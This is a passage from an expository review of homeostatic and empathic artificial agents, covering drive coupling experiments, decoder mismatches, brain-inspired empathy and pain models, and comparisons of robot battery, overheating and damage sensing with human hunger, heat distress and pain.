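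During training, the Possessor has access to both its own five numbers and its own energy level. A second network, the self-decoder, learns to estimate the energy level from the numbers by reducing its squared error. The Possessor then runs the Partner's five numbers through this decoder and takes the result as the Partner's energy. Squaring that result gives an estimate of the Partner's drive, and half of that estimate goes into the Possessor's own drive.

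To find out how much the decoder mattered, Yoshida and Man compared trained decoders with decoders left at their random starting weights. In the cognitive and full conditions, they also varied whether the Possessor observed the Partner's raw expression (type A) or the decoded energy (type B). The figures below are the average number of steps for which both agents survived in the grid world, with 95 per cent confidence intervals over 20 runs.

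| Condition | Trained decoder | Untrained decoder |
|---|---|---|
| Cognitive, type A | 356 ± 29 | 368 ± 31 |
| Cognitive, type B | 342 ± 36 | 295 ± 26 |
| Affective | 2147 ± 558 | 1628 ± 795 |
| Full, type A | 2625 ± 499 | 1125 ± 802 |
| Full, type B | 2812 ± 368 | 1182 ± 791 |

A Partner that starts at its set point and gets no food lasts 333 steps. All the cognitive agents scored close to that, so they more or less let the Partner starve, even those whose decoders estimated its hunger well. With coupling and a trained decoder, the pair survived roughly six to eight times as long.

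Coupled agents with untrained decoders, which read their partner's state at random, lasted roughly three to five times as long as uncoupled agents that read their partner well. Yoshida and Man did not expect this and saw nothing like it in the food-sharing world. They suggest that it may have to do with energy being continuous in the grid.

Results varied widely among the untrained decoders. An interval of ± 791 over 20 runs implies a standard deviation of roughly 1,700 steps, which is larger than the average. Most likely, a few random decoders happened to work well and most hardly worked at all.

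### When the partner's face works differently

The self-decoder succeeds under very favourable conditions, since both agents have only one need, energy, and their faces are identical. Yoshida and Man did not test agents with different faces, but the result is easy to work out in a simple case.

Suppose an expression is a single number, v. The agent's own expression is v = 2s, where s is its distance from the set point, so its decoder learns to halve any input. Its partner is less expressive and shows v = 0.5u, where u is the partner's distance from the set point. The decoder halves this and estimates the distance as 0.25u. Drive is the square of the distance, so the agent's estimate of the partner's drive is one sixteenth of the true figure.

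If the partner is at −0.8, for example, its true drive is 0.64. It shows −0.4, which the agent itself would show at −0.2, so the agent estimates the partner's drive at 0.04.

This can reverse a decision. Say the agent is at −0.3 and has one portion of food worth 0.1. If it eats the food, its own drive falls by 0.05. If it passes the food to its partner, the partner's drive falls by 0.15, which is worth 0.075 to the agent at a coupling weight of 0.5. An agent that read its partner correctly and considered only this portion would pass it. With the mismatched decoder, passing seems to be worth less than 0.005, so the agent eats.

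The makers could correct the error by making the coupling weight sixteen times larger if the agent had only one partner, but this would not work with two partners whose faces differ. If the first is at −0.8 with the muted face and the second is at −0.3 with a face like the agent's own, the agent estimates their drives as 0.04 and 0.09. It therefore feeds the second, although the first is much closer to starving.

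Other mismatches are worse. If the partner's face has the right scale but a cheerful bias, so that it shows v = 2u + 0.8, the decoder returns u + 0.4. When the partner is at −0.4, the agent reads 0 and estimates that the partner has no need. Feeding the partner up to −0.3 would raise the estimated drive from 0 to 0.01, so the agent has a reason to leave it hungry, and a larger coupling weight would strengthen that reason.

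Some errors do no harm, however. If the partner's face is the reverse of the agent's, with v = −2u, the decoder classifies a starving partner as overfed. But squaring removes the sign, so the estimated drive is still correct and falls when the partner eats. An agent that learns from reward would therefore learn to feed the partner.

The agent therefore needs its estimate of the partner's drive to fall when the partner's real drive falls. A random decoder can meet this condition by luck, which may be why some of the untrained decoders worked. These examples are also mild, since both agents at least run on energy. When the partner has a need that the agent lacks, as the bereaved woman did with the care robot, the decoder has nothing to map the partner's expression onto.

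### How accurate does the reading have to be?

Sanyal's model is useful here because every part of it can be inspected. His agents do not learn; he wrote their controller by hand. Before each action, the controller predicts how each option would affect the agent's own internal state and picks the one with the best predicted result. The partner's distress affects this choice only because it is multiplied by a coupling weight and added to the agent's own distress.

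In Sanyal's one-step task, an agent with an energy of 0.55 has a single item of food, and its partner is at 0.20. The agent can eat the food, pass it to its partner or do nothing. It eats when the coupling weight is below about 0.91 and passes the food when the weight is higher. At 0.95, the value Sanyal used in his tests, the agent ends at 0.54 and the partner at 0.44. Without coupling, they end at 0.79 and 0.19.

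In a longer task, the agent has to fetch food from one end of a corridor and carry it past a hazard to its partner at the other end. Without coupling, it fetches the food and eats it. With coupling, it delivers the food on the ninth of 18 steps. The partner finishes with 0.27 energy instead of 0.02, and the agent gives up 0.14 of its own.

In both tasks, coupling raised the rate of helping from 0 to 1. The tasks contain no randomness, so all 64 repetitions of each condition came out the same, and a rate of 1 means only that the agent helped in one particular situation.

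Helping disappeared when Sanyal then switched the coupling off. It also disappeared when he kept the coupling but "shuffled" the partner signal, so that the agent received a wrong figure for its partner's energy. A control operation that left the coupling intact made no difference. The agent was therefore responding to its partner's actual state, not just to an extra number in its own distress.

Yoshida and Man's agents often managed with a decoder that had learned nothing, but their signal was wrong in a different way from Sanyal's. An untrained decoder is a fixed function of the partner's expression. Its output has no sensible units, but the same state always gives the same output, and the Possessor had a million training steps to learn what raised its reward. Sanyal's agent had no chance to adapt, and he does not say how far the shuffled figure was from the true one. The results suggest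 that a badly calibrated reading can still work if it changes with the partner's state, and that an agent that can learn will tolerate more error than one that cannot.

His figures also give a rough limit on how far an agent could underestimate its partner's distress and still help. In his model, reading the distress at some fraction of its true size has the same effect as multiplying the coupling weight by that fraction. In the one-step task, where the weight was 0.95 and agents switched to helping at 0.91, an agent that read its partner's distress just 5 per cent too low would have eaten the food. In the corridor, by contrast, a weight of 0.25 was enough for helping when the agents used little energy, so an agent with a weight of 1 could have read the distress at a quarter of its true size and still made the delivery.

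In the example of the muted face, the agent read its partner's shortfall as a quarter of its true size. Squaring that shortfall reduced the partner's need to a sixteenth. Sanyal's model doesn't square the shortfall in energy to calculate distress, so the same error would reduce the need only to a quarter, and the agent in this corridor would still have helped. The effect of a mismatch therefore depends on the formula for drive and how close the decision was, as well as on the two faces.

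The threshold weights don't carry over from one design to another either. Sanyal found a threshold of 0.91 in one task and no more than 0.25 in another, and Yoshida and Man's agents helped at 0.5. These figures don't establish what weight a care robot should have.

Concern also needs favourable circumstances. When Sanyal raised the agents' energy use to a medium or high level, no weight from 0 to 1 led to a rescue within the time available. Even at the low level, the largest weight left the helper much worse off.

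### Pain in place of hunger

Yi Zeng's group at the Chinese Academy of Sciences has built agents that respond to injury. In *Brain-Inspired Affective Empathy Computational Model and Its Application on Altruistic Rescue Task*, Feng, Zeng and Lu (2022) define artificial pain as an agent's failed prediction about its own body. Their agent moves around a grid and predicts where each move will take it. If it hits a dangerous object, its controls reverse, so a command to go right takes it left. The prediction fails, the agent enters a pain state, and its colour changes from green to red.

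The agent can see its own colour. Its network is made of simulated neurons that fire in pulses, and the connection between two neurons strengthens when they fire in close succession. After 100 rounds of training, seeing red is enough to activate the neurons that represent pain. This is close to the second step of Asada's hypothesis, the mirror system for pain.

A second agent then gets hurt in a closed-off part of the grid and turns red. Seeing this activates the first agent's pain neurons. The first agent moves around until it happens to touch a switch that opens a way out. The injured agent escapes and recovers, and the shared pain stops. This relief serves as the reward, and the first agent finds the shortest route to the switch through reinforcement learning. It does not turn red, because certain neurons fire when it is hurt but not when it only watches. Feng and colleagues regard this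 as a basic ability to distinguish self from other.

The experiment shows that the mechanism can work, but Feng and colleagues give no success rates and no comparison with an agent that lacks the pain system, so we can't tell how reliable it is. The pain also has no degrees, because the model uses only whether the prediction error is above zero. Such an agent could not tell a graze from a broken leg, so it would fail the test of urgency. Recognition is also easy, as with the self-decoder, because both agents turn the same red.

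Zhao, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Building Altruistic and Moral AI Agent with Brain-inspired Emotional Empathy Mechanisms*, tested an agent that loses points by helping. It earns 10 points for reaching its own goal and loses 1 for every step, including those it takes on a detour to help its partner when the partner turns red. The researchers used simulated inhibition to vary how strongly the agent's emotional neurons respond to a partner in distress. At 95 per cent of full strength, the agent helped in every episode once training had settled. At 70 per cent it helped in five to nine episodes out of ten, at 45 per cent in three to six, and at 10 per cent in none.

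With moderate empathy, the agent helped less often when the detour was longer, while a strongly empathic agent helped regardless of the distance. Zhao and colleagues deliberately amplified the reward for relieving shared distress so that altruism would take priority, and the agent's willingness to sacrifice comes from that choice as much as from the distress itself.

Zhao and colleagues also tested faked distress by having the partner turn red half the time when it was safe. Over ten trials, the agent gave real help 124 times, fell for the deception 63 times, and reached its own goal in only four trials. The researchers then had the agent use cognitive empathy, checking the partner's surroundings for actual danger before responding. The deception stopped working, and the agent reached its goal in all ten trials. Zhao and colleagues admit these fakes were easy to detect. Still, an agent that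 responds only to outward signs of distress can be exploited by anyone who can fake them.

In a third test, three agents had to clear ten snowdrifts. Each cleared drift gave every agent 6 points, but the agent that cleared it lost 4, so an agent scored most by leaving the work to the others. Agents without empathy cleared 0.3 drifts on average, and those with full empathy cleared 8.5. Agents that had no emotional model but pooled their rewards cleared 6.7, so sharing rewards was enough to produce most of the effect.

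Zhao and colleagues also tried their model on two Nao robots, small humanoids common in research. An experimenter bent one robot's arm by force, which the robot learned to associate with pain. When the experimenter then bent the other robot's arm, the first one called out "Stop it!" It was responding to the second robot's joint signals, which Zhao and colleagues had fed straight into its network, and not to anything it saw. This works for two robots of the same model, but a person has no joint signals to feed into the network.

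*Mirror-Neuron Patterns in AI Alignment* (2025) looks for shared distress inside a network instead of designing it beforehand. It describes a small network in which one unit drives helping. That unit receives input from units that respond in the same way to the agent's own distress and its partner's, and also from units that tell the two apart. The interpretation is that the network partly processes the partner's distress as its own. If so, it has the same limit as the other systems, since a shared channel is useful only for kinds of distress that both parties have.

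### Partners who are not alike

Agents may also treat partners with the same kind of body differently, depending on their history. In *A Marr-Inspired Framework for Raising “Good” Robots*, Hamburg, Jimenez Rodriguez and colleagues (2025) simulated rats that huddle in one of two groups when young and can comfort other rats as adults. The adults kept members of their own huddle comfortable more of the time than members of the other. When the researchers removed the effects of early huddling, the adults comforted both groups equally.

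In this simulation, body heat only marks when agents pass from youth to adulthood, and the wish to comfort others is built in, so the result is weak evidence about needs. But it does suggest a problem with hoping that care will grow out of early closeness, because the care may go mainly to those who were close.

No published experiment appears to have tested whether agents with different needs will help one another. The closest is a language study, *Emergent Communication for Co-constructed Emotion Between Embodied Agents via Collective Predictive Coding* (Zhang, Hoang and colleagues, 2026), which examined whether two agents can agree on names for emotions when their bodies react differently. Each agent works from recordings of actors portraying eight emotions and a simulated bodily signal for how pleasant and arousing each one is.

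The agents play a naming game. One proposes a label for what both have just experienced, and the other is more likely to accept a label that fits its own state. Zhang and colleagues measure agreement on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Without communication, the agents scored about 0. With communication and matching bodies, they reached 0.51. When one agent's bodily signal for pleasantness or for arousal was a quarter of its normal strength, they reached 0.39. When happiness produced an unpleasant signal in one of them, they still reached 0.49. Agents that accepted every label scored 0.22 at best.

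So two agents can learn shared names for emotions even if they react differently, and a robot might similarly learn from people what their expressions mean. This partly solves the mismatched face problem, at least where both parties can refer to the same events. But neither of Zhang and colleagues' agents needs anything from the other or can do anything for it, so the study tests recognition but not helping.

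The agent with the reversed reaction also shows that agents can agree on the name for a state without agreeing on whether it is welcome. Its bodily signal for happiness lies close to the normal signal for sadness. It can learn to use the same word as its partner for a happy state, but if its own bodily reaction determined its drive, it would find its partner's happiness distressing and try to end it. To avoid this, it would have to learn from its partner whether the state was welcome.

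## Is a low battery like hunger, or an overheating motor like heat distress?

Hunger looks like the easiest human need for a machine to share. *Your Robot Will Feel You Now*, by the computer scientists Angelica Lim and Nilay Yalçin, starts from newborns, who cry when they are hungry, cold, hot or wet. Lim had proposed that a robot could be in similar physical distress, with a low battery corresponding to hunger and hot motors to feeling too hot. The 2017 survey *Emotion in Reinforcement Learning Agents and Robots* also compares a robot's energy level to "human sugar levels".

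Few people think a robot vacuum cleaner feels anything when it drives back to its charger, so Lim and Yalçin ask what distinguishes a robot that has a low battery from one that feels bad about it.

### An artificial insula

Lim and Yalçin start their answer with the insula, a region of the human brain that monitors the body's condition. Damasio and others think it is central to turning bodily states into feelings. Lim and Yalçin suggest that a robot could have a simple artificial version, a hub that receives signals about the body and classes them as good or bad. Low charge switches on a red light directly in an ordinary robot, but in theirs the hub would class low charge as bad and then switch on the light. The hub would switch on the same light if the robot got stuck. It could also change the robot's behavior, for example by slowing it down to save charge, much as a tired dog lies down.

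Lim and Yalçin admit that a pre-programmed list of bad states and responses would presumably not produce real feeling. They compare it to a theme park castle, which has towers and parapets but would be more convincing if craftsmen had built it by the old methods. The equivalent for a robot would be something like a childhood. Lim and the roboticist Hiroshi Okuno built a basic version in 2015, with physical states, an artificial insula and a mirroring system. Human caregivers took part in its development by expressing praise, prohibition, comfort and attention-seeking. Such an upbringing is meant to connect what the robot perceives in people with its own physical states.

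This could help the robot recognize trouble in others. If a caregiver always used a soothing voice when the robot's charge was low, the robot might later take that voice as a sign that someone else was low on charge. That would be useful only if the other person's trouble resembled low charge. The hub is also limited in the same way as any general reading of drive, because the red light doesn't show whether the robot is stuck or short of power.

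Neither the hub nor the upbringing shows whether the robot feels anything. In people, regulation and feeling usually come together, and *Ch. 16 Homeostasis* (2025), a textbook chapter, treats hunger, thirst and feeling hot or cold as manifestations of the brain's homeostatic systems. But that is no reason to expect feeling in everything that regulates itself. Man and Damasio, quoted in Science News, think today's robots do not represent their internal states in a way that would let them experience those states. AlphaGalileo's *A Life-Inspired Framework for More Autonomous and Adaptive AI* describes agents that keep satiation, hydration, body temperature and damage within safe ranges in a virtual world with predators and changing temperatures. Their makers warn against taking this as evidence of consciousness, since robots already monitor their batteries and temperature, and this does not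 imply that they experience them.

### Robots that have to eat

Yoshida, who ran the coupling experiments with Man, has also built machines that maintain only themselves. *Development of the adaptive agent for homeostasis* (Yoshida, 2024), a research grant report, describes the first real robot whose behaviour emerged from homeostasis, using physical readings from inside the robot as interoception. It also reports that simulated agents in a more open-ended world, whose only goal was to keep their internal states steady, learned to build shelters that kept them safe.

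In *Modeling long-term nutritional behaviors using deep homeostatic reinforcement learning*, Yoshida, Arikawa and colleagues (2024) trained a simulated four-legged robot that needs two nutrients, red and blue. Both levels have a set point of 0, and the robot dies if either goes above 1 or below −1, so overeating can also kill it. In the basic version, each level falls by 0.00015 every twentieth of a second, and each ball of food adds 0.1 to one of them, enough to offset about 33 seconds of decline. Without food, a robot starting at the set point would starve in about five and a half minutes.

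The robot's reward is the fall in its drive, minus small penalties for effort and for tilting its body. It gets no reward for walking or for approaching food. It senses its posture, its two nutrient levels and the distance to the nearest food in each direction, and it learns to move its eight joints to reach the food it needs.

Having two nutrients creates a problem that a robot with one battery never faces. Suppose the robot needs 10 units of each, but the only food available contains three units of red for every unit of blue. It cannot reach both targets. Biologists have recorded three ways in which animals compromise:

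- They get as close as possible to the two targets overall. Four portions give 12 red and 4 blue.
- They go as far over one target as they fall short of the other. Five portions give 15 red and 5 blue.
- They ignore one nutrient and satisfy their need for the other. Ten portions give 30 red and 10 blue.

Yoshida and his co-workers reproduced all three patterns with the same reward by changing only the robot's simulated metabolism. To get the second, for example, they let a surplus of one nutrient make up for a shortage of the other. A hungry being's behavior therefore depends on how its body uses food as well as on its targets. A machine with a single charge level has no equivalent of getting enough calories but too little protein or iron.

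Even this robot does not starve as an animal does. Its nutrients are hypothetical, and a level of −0.9 does not weaken its legs. It has homeostasis but hardly any vulnerability, because it works normally until a nutrient level crosses the limit and the simulator ends the episode.

### How human hunger works

The human body stores energy in several forms, so it has no single charge level like a battery's. Blood sugar supplies energy for immediate use, the liver and muscles hold roughly a day's reserve, and fat holds enough for weeks.

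An empty stomach releases the hormone ghrelin, which increases hunger. Fat tissue releases leptin, which reduces it, so hunger tends to grow as fat reserves shrink. During a meal, a stretched stomach and other gut hormones bring on fullness. These signals act on the hypothalamus, a small region deep in the brain, where some neurons promote eating and others restrain it. Hunger also makes other activities less attractive, and *Grounding Context in Embodied Cognitive Robotics* gives play as an example.

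Much of this happens before the body runs short. Ghrelin rises ahead of a person's usual mealtimes, and the body starts to release insulin at the taste of food, before any sugar reaches the blood. In mice, the neurons that promote eating become less active within seconds of the animal finding food. Physiologists call this kind of regulation allostasis, which means that the body predicts a need and prepares for it, sometimes by changing the level it maintains. Appetite is also partly learned. People come to like flavours that have been followed by calories, and to feel hungry in places where they usually eat.

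Hunger may not have a set point in the strict sense. *re smtm negative feedback on negative feedback*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, argues that appetite does involve feedback but only loosely fits the engineer's picture of a target and an error signal. It mentions "settling points" as an alternative. A lake's level, for example, settles where inflow matches outflow, although nothing compares the level with a target. If appetite works partly this way, the formula for drive already simplifies human hunger before anyone applies it to a machine.

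Machines do fairly well at anticipation and learning. Keramati and Gutkin's simulated animals learned to warm up before an expected chill, although their set point never moved. *Linking Homeostasis to Reinforcement Learning* (Yoshida, Sprekeler and Gutkin, 2025) explains that such behaviour can look allostatic because the learning accounts for future rewards as well as present ones.

Yoshida (2025), in *Meta-Reinforcement Learning in Homeostatic Regulation*, gave an agent three places to look for food, with a 1 per cent chance at each step that the food would move. The agent's energy fell by 0.05 per step and rose by 0.12 with each meal. It died if its energy strayed more than 1 from a set point, so it could last only about 20 steps without eating. Agents that sensed only their current energy soon died. Those that also had a memory and information about their last action learned to search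 when the food moved and lived much longer.

### What a charge level leaves out

The five kinds of correspondence give a mixed result for hunger and charge.

| Kind of correspondence | Hungry person | Robot low on charge |
|---|---|---|
| Quantity sensed | Nutrients in the blood, fat reserves, contents of the gut | Energy left in a battery |
| Control structure | Rises before usual meals, competes with other needs, changes during a long shortage | Often a fixed threshold, though a robot can learn to anticipate |
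| Causes, consequences and remedies | Too little food leads to weakness, illness and death; suitable food helps | Using power leads to shutdown; recharging helps |
| Outward signs | Irritability, tiredness, a request for food, or nothing visible | A warning light, slower movement |
| Felt quality | Emptiness and craving | Probably none |

Battery charge is harder to match to a quantity in the human body than the comparison with blood sugar suggests. During a long fast, blood sugar falls somewhat in the first days and then stays fairly steady for weeks, because the body makes its own sugar and burns fat. A robot that used blood sugar to measure hunger would therefore detect only a mild shortage in a starving man.

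Fat reserves are a better match for battery charge, but they have the opposite problem. Someone with 100,000 kilocalories of fat who misses a 700-kilocalorie lunch has used 0.7 per cent of his reserve. If drive is the square of that fraction, it is about 0.00005, even though he may be too hungry to think about much else.

A person's history also matters more than a robot's. A full charge cancels earlier shortages, so a robot needs to track only its present level. An office worker may have last eaten eight hours ago, while a woman who has had half the food she needs for three months ate some toast an hour ago. A robot that treated a meal like a recharge would go to the office worker first, failing the test of urgency.

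The worst effects of hunger build up slowly. In the Minnesota Starvation Experiment of 1944 and 1945, 36 healthy men lived on about half their usual food for six months and lost roughly a quarter of their weight. They became weak and depressed, withdrew from other people and thought about food constantly. A body that goes without food for long enough breaks down its own muscle, including the heart, and loses its resistance to infection. Ten Irish prisoners who refused food in 1981 died after 46 to 73 days.

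A discharged robot usually starts again when somebody plugs it in, but starvation can kill a person, and survivors may have lasting damage, especially if they starved as young children. After someone has gone weeks without food, a large meal makes the body's cells draw phosphate and potassium out of the blood, which can stop the heart, so doctors reintroduce food gradually. A robot that reasoned from its own battery would wrongly expect a full meal to be the best remedy.

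Whether a robot can recover also depends on where it is. NASA's rover Opportunity lost power in a Martian dust storm in 2018 and never made contact again. Christov-Moore and colleagues define a mortal agent as one that can enter a terminal state with no outside reset. Opportunity fits that definition much better than a robot vacuum cleaner does.

Designers can also write a rule for when a robot dies. In *Hedonic quality or reward?*, a robot has energy and hydration levels that run from 0 to 100, with 100 as the set point. If both start at 80, the robot dies after 3 minutes and 20 seconds unless it has found both food and drink. The experimenters can still start another run. Even a permanent shutdown would not give a machine the weeks of weakening that a person goes through before dying.

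### Overheating

An overheating motor looks closer to heat distress than a low battery does to hunger, since a thermometer can measure a motor and a person in the same units. Neurons in the skin and in part of the hypothalamus track a person's temperature. According to OpenStax's *16 section summary*, an animal that is too warm may sweat or pant and look for somewhere cooler, while one that is too cold speeds up its metabolism, narrows its blood vessels and looks for warmth.

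*Learning Thermal-Aware Locomotion Policies for an Electrically-Actuated Quadruped Robot* (2026) sets a limit of 60 °C for a walking robot's motors, far above any body temperature a human could survive. Training penalises a motor only when it heats up too fast for the margin left between its temperature and the limit. If the allowance were 1 per cent of that margin per second, a motor at 40 °C could warm by 0.2 °C per second without a penalty, one at 55 °C by 0.05 °C, and one at 60 °C not at all. Heat also becomes more pressing for people as they approach danger, but the rule has no penalty for cold, which can kill people too.

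A robot can also cope with heat without sensing it. Ségas, Opra and colleagues (2026), in *From Temperature-Limited to Battery-Limited Legged Locomotion*, trained a four-legged robot with a reward based on how hot its motors would eventually get if it kept moving in the same way. The trained controller receives no temperature readings, but it has learned to move in ways that produce less heat and spread it among the motors. Carrying 5 kilograms, the robot overheated and shut down after 19 minutes with an ordinary learned controller. With the new controller, it walked for 174 minutes, until the battery ran out, and its hottest motor was still 14 °C below the shutdown limit. The new controller fails the test of presence because it has no heat variable that could follow a person's distress.

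Other machines do regulate their own temperature. *Biomimetic self-regulation in intrinsically motivated robots* describes an artificial agent, modelled on desert lizards, that moves to places at a suitable temperature while also managing its energy, hydration, security and mating. Its situation is somewhat like that of a person in a heatwave who has to leave the shade to get water.

Many of the remedies match as well. A robot that cools its motors by resting out of the sun would be right to suggest the same to an overheated farm worker. It might not suggest water, because a motor loses no fluid when it cools, while a sweating person loses water and salt. It might also underestimate the danger, because a motor that shuts down in time usually works again once it has cooled, whereas heatstroke can cause permanent brain damage.

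Fever is a harder case because the body raises its own target temperature during an infection, so a man at 38.5 °C may shiver and ask for a blanket. Yoshida and colleagues treat this kind of rise as a temporary move away from the body's ideal state that brings it back sooner overall. A robot that treated every high temperature like an overheating motor would take the blanket away to cool him, even though his body was still warming itself up to the new target.

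### Food as fuel and as building material

Enactivists, who hold that minds grow out of the way living things maintain themselves, think these comparisons rest on a mistaken assumption. The philosopher Hans Jonas argued in *The Phenomenon of Life* (1966) that food is more than fuel. Petrol passes through an engine and leaves its parts as they were, but an organism turns food into its own parts and keeps replacing them. An organism that stops doing this soon ceases to exist, whereas a robot still exists when its battery is flat. For Jonas, this need for constant renewal is why a living thing has a concern for its own existence.

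The cognitive scientist Ezequiel Di Paolo argued in 2003 that a designer can make a robot keep a variable within limits, but those limits matter to the designer and not to the robot. Tom Froese and Tom Ziemke turned this objection into two requirements in 2009. A system must produce and maintain itself, and it must regulate its dealings with the world according to what it needs to continue existing. By this standard, robots with programmed needs fail the first requirement and at best imitate the regulation described in the second.

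In *Emergence of Implicit World Models from Mortal Agents*, Horibe and Yoshida draw on theoretical biology to propose homeostasis as an open-ended goal for artificial agents. Froese and Ziemke would presumably object that this copies the regulation found in living things but leaves out their self-production.

A functionalist would reply that the pattern of causes and effects matters, not the turnover of material. If having one's own parts at stake is essential, engineers could build a machine that wears out and has to find materials for its repairs. Enactivists could accept such a machine, because they object to how present robots are organised, not to metal itself. The functionalist can also point out that a robot can work out that someone is hungry without having a stake in its own existence.

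That last point is right, but the enactivists have still identified a difference between hunger and low charge. The body builds itself from food, so an underfed child stops growing, a wound heals slowly, and a shortage during pregnancy affects the baby, whereas a drained battery does not thin a robot's frame. These differences are in causes and consequences, so they count against the analogy even for a functionalist.

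### Which parts of hunger could transfer?

A low battery is a reasonable analogue for ordinary hunger between meals. In both cases, a supply runs down with use, the shortage becomes more pressing and pushes other activities aside, and replenishing the supply brings relief. A robot could infer from its own case that someone who has missed breakfast will want food more as the morning goes on, and that she should eat before a long journey. If it offered suitable food instead of electricity, it would usually do the right thing. Its own case would give it little guidance after weeks of shortage, because the urgency and the safe remedy would then depend on how the person had been deprived over time, and a battery's charge has no comparable history.

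Some hungry people do not want food. A man fasting for Ramadan does not want a robot to bring him lunch, and a woman with anorexia may need food badly but be frightened when it is offered. For people who cannot afford to eat, hunger also involves choosing between food, rent and medicine, and some go without food because they are ashamed to be seen at a food bank.

A low battery has no counterpart to the poverty or shame that can accompany human hunger. Designers could try adding variables for them, and Yoshida, Sprekeler and Gutkin mention a proposal that people treat financial goals as set points. But a low "money" variable would only be one more shortage, while poverty limits what a person can do about all her other shortages. Shame is even less like a low battery, because it depends on what a person believes others think of her.

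Battery charge has no counterpart to a parent's fear for her child either, though coupling the parent's drive to the child's can represent part of it. Suppose a mother is 0.4 below her set point for food and her son is 0.5 below his. A meal restores 0.2, and she gives his drive the same weight as her own. Eating the meal would lower her total drive by 0.12, but giving it to her son would lower it by 0.16, so she gives it to him. A robot that measures only her own hunger brings her one meal and then finds her as hungry as before. If it had brought two, both would have eaten, because giving her son the second meal would lower her total drive by only 0.08, while eating it herself would still lower it by 0.12.

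## Is detecting damage like bodily pain?

A robot's skin is more obviously like a person's skin than a battery is like a stomach. A knife can cut either skin and a stove can burn it, and robots and people can both limit the harm if they detect the damage quickly. Roboticists often call this detection "pain", but medical researchers would call it nociception, a nervous system's response to a harmful stimulus. In people, it begins with nociceptors, nerve endings that fire when pressure, heat or chemicals threaten to injure the tissue around them.

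Pain is an experience, and it can occur without nociception. In 2020, the International Association for the Study of Pain (IASP) revised its definition of pain to "an unpleasant sensory and emotional experience" that accompanies actual or potential tissue damage, or resembles an experience that does (Raja, Carr and colleagues, 2020, *The Revised IASP definition of pain*). According to the accompanying notes, nobody can infer pain solely from activity in sensory neurons, and others should respect a person's report of pain.

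The phrase about resemblance replaced a 1979 clause about experiences "described in terms of such damage", which seemed to leave out babies, most animals and anyone else who cannot describe what they feel. The philosopher Peter Singer and two colleagues, whom the task force also consulted, thought the old definition had confused being in pain with how others can tell that someone is in pain. A damage sensor can help only with telling whether someone is in pain.

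Cohen, Weisman and Quintner argue in *Paradoxes weaken the International Association for the Study of Pain definition* that the new wording is still confused, because it ties pain to tissue damage and then accepts pain without any. They would rather tie pain to nociception, but even then, counting injuries would not measure pain.

### The parts of pain

A woman who touches a hot pan can tell where it hurts, how much, and that the pain burns rather than aches. This is the sensory part of pain. She also finds the pain unpleasant (the affective part) and wants to cool her hand and stay away from the pan (the motivational part). Asada describes two sets of brain pathways, one for the sensory part and another for the affective and motivational parts.

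Someone who touches a hot pan may pull her hand away before she feels anything, because the withdrawal reflex runs through the spinal cord. The neuroanatomist Bud Craig traced the cord's connections in animals. In *How Are Feelings Represented in the Human Brain?*, he reports that a group of spinal cells that many researchers had linked to pain connects mostly to a region that controls movement. A different group, nearer the surface of the cord's grey matter, carries signals for pain, temperature and itch. He concludes that other researchers had confused withdrawal from a painful stimulus with the feeling of pain.

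For about a century, most scientists had grouped pain with touch. Craig (2001), in *The neural representation of the physiological condition of the body*, instead groups it with hunger, thirst and itch, as a feeling that reflects the state of the body. In his account, pain arises when the body faces a threat that its internal mechanisms cannot put right without help from behaviour. Blood can clot in a small cut without any action by the injured person, but someone with a broken ankle has to stop walking on it to keep weight off it. Craig (2003), in *A new view of pain as a homeostatic emotion*, gave the theory its usual name. He calls pain an emotion because he takes it to be both a sensation and a motivation.

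Craig's theory that pain is an aspect of homeostasis is the best support that physiology offers for comparing pain with a machine's regulated variables. If the theory is right, the body's undamaged state could be a set point, like a battery's target charge, and damage would be a distance from it. But the theory also sets a demanding standard, because it counts the urge to act as part of pain. A machine that only registers the location and force of a blow has a counterpart to the sensory part of pain, but not to that urge.

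### Robots that pull away

In Karel Čapek's play *R.U.R.*, the robots feel almost no pain and keep damaging themselves, so a scientist makes them sensitive to it. Kuehn and Haddadin had a similar purpose in *An Artificial Robot Nervous System To Teach Robots How To Feel Pain* (2016). Engineers had put much more work into protecting people from robots than into protecting robots from collisions.

Their system uses a simulated skin two centimetres thick, filled with artificial neurons that fire in spikes. The spikes encode how deep and how fast an object has pressed, how much stress it caused, and how often the contact has repeated. The controller then sorts these signals into four classes.

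| Robot pain | Kind of contact | Response |
|---|---|---|
| None | None, or soft | Carry on with the task and correct for the push |
| Light | Could cause harm or get in the way | Draw back smoothly, then return |
| Moderate | Strong collision | Draw back faster and further, and recover more slowly |
| Severe | Could damage the robot | Abandon the task and yield to any push until a person steps in |

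Kuehn and Haddadin tried this on a real robot arm with a sensor at its tip. When it brushed a cup of freshly boiled water, each joint moved back by five degrees and the arm waited four seconds before it started to recover. Repeated knocks made the arm temporarily stiffer. No other effect lasted beyond the contact, so the arm would touch the same cup again the next day. Kuehn and Haddadin say they are modelling nociceptive signals, not the emotional experience of pain.

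In *Design and Human Evaluation of Tactile Withdrawal Reflexes* (2026), Babayeva, Rustler and Hoffmann covered an industrial arm with ten air-filled pads and measured the change in pressure inside each. The arm does not react to a touch that changes the pressure by less than 6 hectopascals. Above that, a "pain gain" rises along a curve, to 0.35 at 12 hectopascals and 1 at 20. The arm stops its task, withdraws, returns to its previous position and resumes.

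Babayeva and colleagues compared three ways for a machine to withdraw from touch. One copied the human reflex, so the joints that moved depended on where the touch landed. Another moved the touched pad directly away from the contact. The simplest made the same movement whatever the touch. Fifteen volunteers tried all three, and in direct comparisons they judged the simplest to be the safest, most natural and most human-like. The version that copied the human reflex did not come first on any measure. Babayeva and colleagues suggest that the volunteers valued predictability. The result also shows that how humanlike a reaction seems to an observer depends little on the mechanism behind it.

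Both arms interrupt their tasks, which is the closest they come to pain taking over a person's attention. Once the contact ends, they have nothing left to respond to, while a cook with a burned hand is still distracted an hour later.

### Skins that register injury

In Asada's soft touch sensor, a rubber disc containing iron particles sits above four small coils. Pressing the rubber moves the iron, which changes the electrical behaviour of the coils, and the sensor uses this change to calculate the force in three directions. A hammer blow produces a sharper curve in the sensor's output than a rub does.

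Detection does not yet trigger a protective response. Asada plans a pain pathway alongside the one for touch, with a "gate" between them like the one that lets people dull a pain by rubbing the sore spot. Linking the sensory side of pain with its affective and motivational side is first on his list of unfinished technical work. The first step in his hypothesis that robot pain could lead to morality depends on that link. In his 2023 talk *Robot pain is a key component for the artificial conscious mind*, Asada ranked building the touch and pain system as the step he was most confident about.

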